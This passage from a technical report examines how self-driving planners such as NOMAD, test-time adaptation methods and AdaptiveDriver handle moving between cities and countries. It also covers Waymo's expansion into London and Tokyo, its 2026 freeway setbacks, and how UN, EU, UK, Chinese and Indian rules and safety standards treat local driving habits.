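Here R(θ) is the reinforcement-learning objective, which makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. π₀ is the original Boston planner, π_θ is the adapted one, and o is what a vehicle observes. The KL divergence, introduced with GeoDrive-Bench, is large when the adapted planner gives almost no probability to an action that was likely under the original. The weight λ is 0.08. A higher weight keeps the driving more human-like but limits how much the planner can adapt to the new roads.

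Training took a billion steps, or 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The next table gives the closed-loop results in Singapore. The realism score compares speeds, accelerations, distances to other vehicles and road departures with those in human recordings. NOMAD's results are ranges because the team reports several versions from the same training, and the versions with higher success are less realistic.

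| Planner | Success (%) | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation planner, unchanged | 42.25 | 0.6795 |
| Imitation planner trained on 3,200 Singapore scenarios | 55.49 | 0.7011 |
| NOMAD | 87.28 to 94.27 | 0.7570 to 0.7697 |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the simulator's actions | 88.26 | 0.8056 |

NOMAD raised the success rate from 42% to over 90% and the realism score from 0.679 to about 0.765. Both parts of the objective mattered. A policy trained by self-play from scratch, without the Boston planner, also reached its goals almost every time, but it drove less realistically.

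A vehicle succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds. The simulator lets vehicles continue after a collision, so a vehicle that hits something on the way can still succeed. Some versions of NOMAD scored higher than the converted human drives, which is a reason not to treat the success rate as a measure of good driving.

NOMAD also used a little information from Singapore traffic. The team estimated traffic density from recorded scenes and, because the map had no speed limits, used the highest starting speed recorded in each map section. A developer could get both from public sources. Moderate errors in the density hardly changed the results.

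### How much of the difference is in the map?

Two experiments by Wang and colleagues support their hypothesis that much of the difference between cities comes from the map. Self-play training on Boston scenarios improved the Boston planner's driving in Singapore much less than the same training on Singapore's map did, so extra practice alone does not explain the gain. Adding human demonstrations from Singapore to the self-play training improved the results only modestly over NOMAD.

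Driving on the left accounts for little of the difference. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic drove on the right raised the unchanged Boston planner's success rate only from 42.25% to 43.96%.

NOMAD reduced the share of vehicles that did not reach their goal from 57.7% to 7.7%. Of that 50-point drop, 35 points came from fewer failures that involved leaving the road, and another 14 came from fewer vehicles running out of time without leaving the road or colliding. Failures that involved only a collision fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. The planner therefore mainly learned to follow unfamiliar roads, which is an adaptation to input shift.

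These experiments provide much less evidence about norm shift, because copies of the same planner drove all the vehicles in the main test. As in the earlier junction game, more than one convention can be stable, and self-play rewards the copies for agreeing on one whether or not local drivers use it. Copies that always let the car already in the junction go first will rarely collide with each other, but the same planner will edge out and be hit among drivers who insist on their right of way.

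The KL term also ties NOMAD to the source country's habits. Suppose that the original planner yields in 90% of merges and local drivers yield in 60%. The divergence between the two rates is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23,

which costs only about 0.02 after multiplying by λ, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The planner could easily afford the change, but it has no reason to make it. Every other simulated driver started with the 90% rate too, and nothing on the map indicates that the local rate is 60%.

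Wang and colleagues also tested NOMAD among vehicles that replayed recorded human drives. Its success rate fell but stayed well above the unchanged planner's. They attribute the drop to the loss of conventions NOMAD had learned in self-play, such as merges that rely on the other vehicle to make room. Replayed vehicles can't make room, so the drop does not measure how far NOMAD's conventions differ from those of Singapore drivers.

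In another test, planners from five separate training runs drove together as successfully as copies from a single run, so their success did not depend on a convention that works only within one run. But all five started from a Boston imitation planner and stayed close to it, so they could easily have shared a convention that Singapore drivers do not use. The researchers list local driving culture among the things a map captures poorly.

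A developer could combine a map with a small number of local observations. In the earlier calculation, about 369 independent merges were enough to estimate a yielding rate to within five percentage points. The developer could then make some simulated drivers refuse to yield during self-play, matching the local rate. This approach needs far less data than training a planner by imitation, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviours to measure.

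### Models that change while they drive

Test-time adaptation changes a model's parameters during use, without labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes a method that adjusts 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and takes about 18 milliseconds per frame. The method minimises the sum of the uncertainty of the perception outputs and the squared distance between the car's current position and the position the model predicted from the previous frame.

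The table compares SparseDrive's results in the Boston-to-Singapore test described earlier, before and after adaptation.

| Place | Path error before (m) | Path error after (m) | Collision rate before (%) | Collision rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, for reference | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

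Path error and collision rate both fell in every district after adaptation, but adaptation closed only 10% to 36% of the gap between each district's path error and Boston's. Even the lowest collision rate after adaptation was six times the Boston rate.

The test was also open-loop, which probably made adaptation easier. A human drove the recorded car, so its actual position gave the model information about how a local driver behaved. A driverless car would mostly be where its own earlier plan had sent it. If that plan was to wait at a junction indefinitely, the car's position would match the model's prediction exactly, and this part of the objective would produce no correction.

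Five models also drove ten closed-loop routes in a simulator, with noisy camera images rather than a new country as the distribution shift. Their average driving scores improved with adaptation, and one model collided on four routes instead of seven. When the team had tried several configurations, it reported the one with the best score after adaptation, so a developer should expect worse results.

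#### Drift

The main danger is that errors accumulate, because each change starts from the result of the last one. The method has three safeguards. It keeps a running average of recent parameter values, limits each parameter to within 0.005 of that average, and accepts a change only if the new parameters would have predicted the car's current position better than the old ones. Without these safeguards, adaptation to noisy images increased SparseDrive's path error in one part of the test. Results still got worse in some scenarios with the safeguards in place.

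The safeguards do not limit the total change, since the average itself moves. After each step, the new average is 80% of the old average plus 20% of the new value. If a parameter is always at the upper limit, the average rises by

0.2 · 0.005 = 0.001

per step. Over a 20-second recording with two frames per second, that adds up to 0.04. After 1,000 frames, or a little over eight minutes, it is 1. This is a large change for the scale parameters that the method adjusts, which usually start at 1 before training. Real updates would partly cancel out, and the researchers reset the parameters after each recorded scene. A car that never reset them could move much further from the version that its developer tested.

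#### Approval of a changing model

If 100 cars adapt separately, the company soon has 100 different planners on the road, none identical to the one it tested. After a crash, investigators would need the exact parameters the car was using at that moment. Adaptation can also weaken a monitor that relies on the model's confidence, because it trains perception to be confident even when it is wrong.

A safer approach would be to keep the cars' parameters fixed and use the cars to collect data. Engineers could then train one new version, test it and release it to the whole fleet. If a developer does let the parameters change while the cars are on the road, it should limit how far each one can move from its approved value and reset them all at fixed intervals. These measures do not guarantee safe behaviour, since even a small change in a parameter can turn a decision to wait into a decision to go.

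### Changing only the assumptions about other drivers

A planner with fixed parameters can also respond to local behaviour. AdaptiveDriver, which Vasudevan and colleagues built from their study of four cities, improves on PDM-Closed. The original generates candidate paths at different speeds and sideways positions, simulates each one, and chooses the highest-scoring one. In those simulations, other vehicles keep their current velocity whatever the ego vehicle does.

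AdaptiveDriver makes the simulated vehicles react. A network called BehaviorNet predicts the parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model, such as the minimum gap and the maximum braking, from the lane map and the last two seconds of nearby vehicles' movements. One version uses a single set of parameters for each city. The other chooses among the 16 groups of driving styles described earlier, so it can use different parameters for streets with cautious traffic and streets with aggressive traffic in the same city.

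| Planner | Difficult scenarios, reactive traffic | Difficult scenarios, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.18 | 65.07 |
| AdaptiveDriver, one set per city | 78.02 | 70.11 |
| AdaptiveDriver, 16 groups | 78.87 | 73.25 |

The improvement was larger with replayed human traffic, which suggests that AdaptiveDriver does not benefit only from sharing a car-following formula with the simulator. On ordinary scenarios with reactive traffic, it improved the score only slightly, from 91.79 to 93.49.

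A developer can test every group before launch, which is impossible for a model that keeps changing its parameters. But AdaptiveDriver can choose only among the styles in its training data. Each style describes how a vehicle follows the one ahead, so none covers a motorcyclist who squeezes between two cars. Two seconds of movement is also too little to estimate how often drivers yield.

The same idea could work with a longer memory. Suppose that a planner starts with a yielding rate of 90% and gives that estimate the weight of ten encounters, nine yields and one refusal. If 18 of the next 30 local drivers yield, the new estimate is

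(9 + 18) / (10 + 30) = 67.5%.

The developer could test the planner in simulation at rates from 50% to 95%, and have the car avoid negotiated merges whenever the estimate falls outside that range. Engineers could read the estimate directly, and investigators could recover it after a crash. The planner would still need a safe margin while it learned, because its first estimate of 90% would be too high.

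### Whom to imitate

Training on local recordings makes sense only if local driving is worth copying. If 30% of recorded drivers squeeze past a bus as passengers get off, an imitation planner learns to do so about 30% of the time. The planner may crash less often than the people it copies, because it won't fall asleep or look at a phone. But it will also copy the small margins they leave, and it may lack the eye contact or local knowledge that makes those margins tolerable.

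A company can choose to train only on "good" drivers, but crash records are a poor way to find them. A driver who averages five crashes per million kilometres and covers 10,000 kilometres a year has a 95% chance of a year without a crash. For a driver with twice that crash rate, the chance is still 90%. Excluding everyone who crashed in the past year would leave nine out of ten of the more dangerous drivers in the training data.

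Filtering by driving style excludes more, but how much depends on whose standard the company applies. The median time gap for cars in the Chennai recordings was 1.21 seconds, so a filter that required two seconds would remove more than half of the car-following examples. Most of the remaining examples would probably come from emptier roads. The planner would then learn careful driving in light traffic but have few examples of dense traffic, where it needs the most help. A filter that kept only strictly legal driving would remove the creeping left turn and could bring back the freezing problem.

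A better filter might remove manoeuvres that forced others to brake hard or swerve. This could keep a slow, predictable left turn but exclude one that scatters pedestrians at a crossing. The company would still have to decide how much swerving is too much in a place where riders steer around cars all day, and whether saving a passenger a minute can justify any extra risk to a pedestrian. People who walk and ride on those streets have a stronger claim to answer that second question than engineers in another country.

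The prediction module should learn from all the recordings, including the worst driving, because the car will encounter drivers like that. Only the planner's examples need to be filtered for polite driving. If a company filtered the prediction module's examples too, the module would predict that other drivers are more polite than they are.

Reinforcement learning, which trained CaRL to recover well from its own errors, avoids copying local drivers, but designing the reward requires a similar judgement about how to weigh safety against progress. Under NOMAD's reward, a vehicle that hits another for one time step and still reaches its goal receives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, before any discount for delay, while one that waits safely and never arrives receives nothing. Wang and colleagues kept the reward simple to test their method, but a company would have to choose weights it could justify to the people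 outside the car.

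## What companies have done abroad and what regulators require

When a driverless taxi company enters a new country, people usually drive its cars first, to map the streets and record the traffic. The software then drives with a trained person at the wheel, while engineers validate it in simulation and on closed courses. Driverless trials come next, followed by a public service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is following this order in London and Tokyo. As of December 2026, it appears not to have started driverless trials in either city.

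### Waymo in London and Tokyo

| Stage | London | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and recording with human drivers | From December 2025 | From 2025 |
| Software driving, with a trained person at the wheel | By April 2026 | By September 2026 |
| Driverless trials | No permit by November 2026 | No permit by September 2026 |
| Driverless public service | Expected in 2027 | Planned for 2027 |

In October 2025, Waymo announced that it intended to offer driverless rides in London the following year (Waymo, 2025). Human drivers began driving its cars there in December (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*). By late January, about 24 human-driven cars were collecting data (Coast FM, 2026, *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'*).

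In April, Waymo (2026) reported that local professionals had driven tens of thousands of miles in London, which allowed it to train the software in a simulation of the city. The cars had also been through closed-course tests, and the software had begun driving on London's roads with specialists at the wheel.

In September, Waymo still hoped to carry passengers in London with nobody at the wheel by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. By November, it had neither a permit nor the operating guidelines it needed from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* now gives 2027 as the likely start. The missing permit is enough to explain the delay, so the delay doesn't show whether the software is ready.

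Waymo first worked on public roads outside the United States in Tokyo, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo, Japanese partners target driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027*. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu recorded streets, signs, junctions and traffic patterns. Info7's *Primer servicio de robotaxis de Japón llegará en 2027* lists driving on the left, narrow streets, and many pedestrians and cyclists among the difficulties. By September 2026, the software was driving with Nihon Kotsu drivers on board, according to Tokyo Weekender's *Tokyo Could See Fully Driverless Robotaxis by 2027*.

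The partners plan to start with a small driverless fleet in 2027 and expand to about 100 cars. They still need permits, and The Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* reports that Japanese rules require a person in the driver's seat at every level of automation. *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (Moon, 2026) reports that the two companies will also test Toyota's bZ4X there in 2027. If the sensors sit in different places on that car, Waymo will have to separate the resulting input shift from any effect of Japanese driving habits.

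### What the test miles can establish

Tens of thousands of miles are more than enough to measure driving norms. If Waymo's drivers covered 30,000 miles (48,000 kilometres) in London at an average of 15 km/h, that is 3,200 hours, or about 64,000 merges at the 20 an hour assumed earlier. Estimating a yielding rate to within five percentage points takes about 369 independent merges, so Waymo could estimate separate rates for more than 170 combinations of place and time of day, though it appears to have published none.

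The same mileage is far too small to measure the rate of serious crashes. Waymo reported in April that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same American areas. It estimated that its cars, driving about 4 million miles a week, prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. These figures imply that human drivers would have one such crash about every 4.2 million miles, and Waymo's cars one about every 53 million.

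To show with 95% confidence that its London cars have a lower serious-crash rate than the human rate of one per 4.2 million miles, Waymo would need to drive three times that distance, or 12.6 million miles, without a serious crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take almost three and a half years to do this. The decision to remove the safety driver in London therefore has to rely on other evidence.

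Waymo's record in the United States, the source country, covers 170 million driverless miles. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would necessarily carry over to London's complex road network.

### Supervised services in London and Zagreb

Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that each car has a driver because the companies chose the older of two legal routes. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and take legal responsibility for the journey. A newer permit scheme has allowed driverless pilots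 since 15 May, but no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage by early September.

During a demonstration for AFP two days before the launch, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben. One intervention is not enough to estimate how often operators need to take over. To learn about norm shift from such events, Wayve would need to record what the other road users did and what the software had predicted they would do.

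The Chinese company Baidu and the ride-hailing company Lyft hope to open a driverless London service in 2027. Lyft's Freenow subsidiary is testing about 24 Baidu cars in the borough of Brent, according to UA.News' *London Mayor Khan calls for cap on robotaxis*. Danny O'Gorman, who runs Freenow in the UK and Ireland, said two difficulties are roadworks and obeying traffic rules in a city where other drivers do not always obey them. The second is the conflict between law and custom discussed earlier, which arises even in a city with good road markings and many traffic lights.

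Zagreb had a commercial service before London did. The Croatian company Verne runs it with technology from China's Pony.ai. The cars in both cities still carry a supervisor, so there is no evidence yet from either on how a car handles its own mistakes without human help.

### Chinese operators in the Gulf

Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities and have expanded to Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia with Uber or local partners, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*. In November 2025, WeRide and Uber announced the start of driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi.

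The Abu Dhabi service is good evidence that a company can move a driverless system between countries. It's weaker evidence about moving from orderly traffic to dense mixed traffic, because this system moved in the opposite direction. Electric scooters and bicycles are common in many Chinese cities, whereas the Gulf services run mostly on wide, well-marked roads with far fewer two-wheelers. A planner with margins that suit scooters in Wuhan may be overcautious in Abu Dhabi, but it is less likely to encounter a rider in a gap it predicted would stay empty.

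The operators also choose the districts and hours of service. There appear to be no published crash or intervention rates for the same software in both China and the Gulf, so the size of the shift is unknown.

### Waymo's 2026 setbacks in the United States

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters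 involved no injuries or collisions.

Kelety reports that the department also knew of similar incidents in construction zones on 18 May. In June, Waymo recalled 3,900 cars because their software could take them into closed freeway construction zones (LBC, *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*). The November incidents suggest that the recall did not fully solve the problem, though Waymo has not published their cause.

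None of these incidents involved geographic shift. The November incidents happened in the Bay Area, where Waymo had offered driverless rides since 2024. A construction zone changes the road from one day to the next, so it is an input shift over time in an area the software already covers. The traffic break was a rare event in an area where Waymo already operated. A car might have detected every police vehicle correctly without having learned that all other traffic must stay behind them. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local station that automated cars often miss this kind of context.

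Floods can fall on either side of the line. The overall failure rate depends on how often each kind of scene occurs:

failure rate = Σ p(scene) · p(failure | scene).

Suppose a car wrongly drives into half of the flooded streets it meets. If one trip in 1,000 meets a flood at home, the car makes this mistake on 0.5 trips per 1,000. In a city where 20 trips in 1,000 meet a flood, it makes the mistake on 10. The software handles floods equally badly in both places, and the rate per trip is higher in the second city only because floods are more common there. This is still an input shift, because the water changes the scene rather than other drivers' habits.

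These cases matter for a move abroad because the car will still have the same weaknesses there. A planner that misreads a closed ramp in California will also encounter closures in London, where the cones, signs and diversions look different. When it fails there, engineers may blame British driving habits for a fault the car already had at home. They could compare failures of the same type in both countries before attributing any of them to norm shift.

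WFTV reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 American operating areas before suspending it. The suspension narrowed Waymo's operational design domain but left its city services running. Philip Koopman, an automated-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that losing freeways makes airport trips much less attractive. A narrower domain therefore loses a company business, which gives it a reason to argue for a wider one.

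### Dense mixed traffic and the Indian developers

No driverless public service appears to run in traffic like that recorded in Chennai or Delhi. China and the United States together had about 8,000 privately run robotaxis in more than two dozen major cities at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The Chinese services come closest because they drive among many two-wheelers. But Chinese cities often give scooters their own lanes and enforce many traffic rules by camera, so a good record there would not show that the cars could drive safely at an Indian junction where few drivers keep to lanes.

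Minus Zero, in Bengaluru, and Swaayatt Robots, in Bhopal, are developing driving systems for Indian roads and have demonstrated them in public and in videos. The demonstrations show that a car can get through some dense traffic without freezing, which several of the planners discussed earlier might not manage. Neither company appears to have published crash or intervention rates, and demonstrations alone can't establish how often the systems fail.

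If a car crosses ten junctions in a video without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 26% per junction, because

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Companies can choose which drives to publish, which weakens the evidence further. A system that needs help on half of its drives has a 97% chance of completing at least one of five drives without it.

A measured test in Bengaluru would fix the routes and times in advance and report every drive. It would report interventions per merge or turn as well as per kilometre, since a car can cover many easy kilometres between difficult junctions. It would also record how often other road users had to brake or swerve, because a car can cross a junction without an intervention by forcing others to make room.

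### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries that apply the rules under the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle in all of them without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

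The 1958 version is UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). An official of the forum's working group told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. The British government also expected early 2027, although UN News (2026) reported a wait of only about a month.

The global version of the rules requires manufacturers to maintain a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and present a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor and report performance after launch, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

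These summaries include no requirement for manufacturers to measure local driving habits. The closest requirement is proof that the system complies with traffic law. Mutual recognition could widen this gap. If Germany approves a car after road tests among German drivers, another country may accept that approval without the car having been tested among its own drivers. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

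Approving a vehicle is also separate from permitting a company to run a service. A country that accepts a foreign vehicle approval can still decide where driverless taxis may carry passengers, and it can consider local evidence in that decision.

### The European Union

The EU has had technical rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. An EU approval is valid in every member state, although the rules originally covered only small series of at most 1,500 cars of one type a year. Vehicles must comply with the traffic rules of the country where they drive, and manufacturers must report safety problems after launch. Member states control where and how local services operate.

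This arrangement deals with differences in written law between countries such as Finland and Italy. It leaves differences in driving habits, such as yielding and following distance, to the manufacturer's safety argument and the authorities that permit the service.

For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering defining the human standard as the skill of someone qualified to enter training as a driving examiner, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Part of that skill is specific to the Netherlands, such as knowing what Dutch cyclists will do.

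### The UK's "careful and competent" standard

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will require a separate authorisation before a car may drive itself on British roads outside the pilot schemes. The car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers will judge safety with the help of a statement of principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport considers this a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

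The department published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. The department does not appear to have published a final version by December. Fortune (2025) reported that the Act would be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

Principle 10 comes closest of these rules to requiring evidence of local behaviour. A developer should design its vehicle for the territory where the vehicle will operate. If the developer uses data from human drivers to judge safety, the data should come from comparable places and represent unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Under this principle, crash comparisons from Phoenix would not be enough on their own to judge safety in London.

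Law-abiding drivers are a sensible benchmark, because a regulator would not want to call a car safe for driving only as well as a drunk driver. The prediction module still needs recordings of all drivers, but principle 10 covers only the data used to judge safety. Principle 3, which calls on vehicles to predict hazards, covers forecasting in general terms.

The department rejected a numerical target for crashes. It argues that early services will be too small to give statistically significant results, and that crashes can only be counted after launch. Its draft relies on observable behaviour instead. British driving examiners and vehicle engineers have already adapted the framework for the human driving test into a set of competencies for automated cars, initially for commercial pilot schemes.

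An examiner on a London street could notice a car that waits too long or relies on other drivers to brake. But one test drive includes few encounters. If 10% of drivers refuse to yield, a drive with 20 merges has a 12% chance of including no refusals, so a car that handles every refusal badly could still pass.

The local licensing authority must also consent before the government can permit a driverless service that resembles a taxi or private hire service. In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL). The authority can consider local policies when deciding, so TfL could ask for data on yielding rates or near misses from London's streets. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have the power to license these services itself.

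### China and India

China helped draft the UN rules and is preparing a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Wang Xuemei's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the draft national standard was complete and awaiting approval in June, and that it includes standardised test scenarios. These scenarios make companies' results comparable, but their value for testing how a system handles different driving norms depends on how the simulated or hired drivers behave.

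India is party to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so it has no duty to accept European or Japanese approvals. Its Motor Vehicles Act is written for licensed human drivers, and the country appears to have no dedicated approval route for driverless taxis. A foreign company would need permission for each trial, and the law does not specify which local behaviour to measure first.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

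Two voluntary standards deal more directly with what a developer does not know. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when every component works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to find unknown hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from known ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

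With this approach, a developer can miss a norm shift that makes known scenarios more frequent without creating new ones. For example, the developer may have accepted the risk of another driver refusing to yield during a merge because this happens in only 10% of merges at home. If the rate is 40% abroad, the risk is four times as large, even though the list of scenarios is still complete. A developer that follows ISO 21448 in a new country should therefore re-estimate how often each known scenario occurs as well as look for new ones.

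Under UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. A developer might claim that its car merges safely in Bengaluru and argue that the planner keeps enough margin if at least 80% of drivers yield. A reviewer can then ask for the Bengaluru data behind the 80%, and would see that recordings from Phoenix don't support it.

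UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the argument still holds after launch. The yielding rate could be one. If it fell below 80%, the developer would have to revise the safety case even if no crash had occurred. Neither standard gives a developer permission to drive anywhere, though a regulator can require compliance with them or take it into account.

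| Rules or standard | Status in late 2026 | Does approval carry over to other countries? | Evidence about local behaviour | Who reports problems after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 | Yes, between countries that apply it | Compliance with traffic law | The manufacturer |
| UN rules under the 1998 agreement | Adopted in June | No | Compliance with traffic law | The manufacturer, once national law requires it |
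| EU rules | In force since 2022 | Within the EU | Compliance with local traffic law | The manufacturer |
| UK Act | Pilots open, full system expected in 2027 | No, a British authorisation is still necessary | Yes, under a draft principle | The company supplies data, and the government reports yearly |
| China | National standard awaiting approval in June | No | Standardised scenarios | Depends on the final standard |
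| India | No dedicated route | No | None specified | No dedicated duty |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | It grants no approval | Scenarios in the area of use | The developer monitors, without a duty to tell a regulator |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | It grants no approval | Evidence for each local claim | The developer monitors, without a duty to tell a regulator |

### Reporting a shift before it causes a crash

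Rules that require a report only after an incident can miss the early signs of a norm shift. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars each try to merge 20 times an hour for ten hours a day, or 20,000 times a day in total. If other drivers yield 90% of the time, they refuse 2,000 times a day. If they yield 60% of the time, they refuse 8,000 times. If one refusal in 100,000 leads to a crash, the fleet would average one crash every 50 days at the first rate and one every 12.5 days at the second. The shared monitor described earlier would detect the change within minutes.

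A regulator that receives only crash reports would probably wait almost two weeks for the first sign of the shift, and much longer before it could distinguish a rise in crashes from chance. It could learn of the shift on the first day if the permit stated the yielding rate assumed in the safety case and required the company to report any lasting departure from it. British law already lets the government demand data from companies, so the UK could add such a condition without waiting for other countries to agree.

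In California, the warning came from incidents. The state restricted Waymo within a week of the November construction-zone incursion, but nearly six months after similar incursions in May. It will lift the restrictions when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problems. After a norm shift, such a demonstration should include the tests of revised forecasts described earlier.
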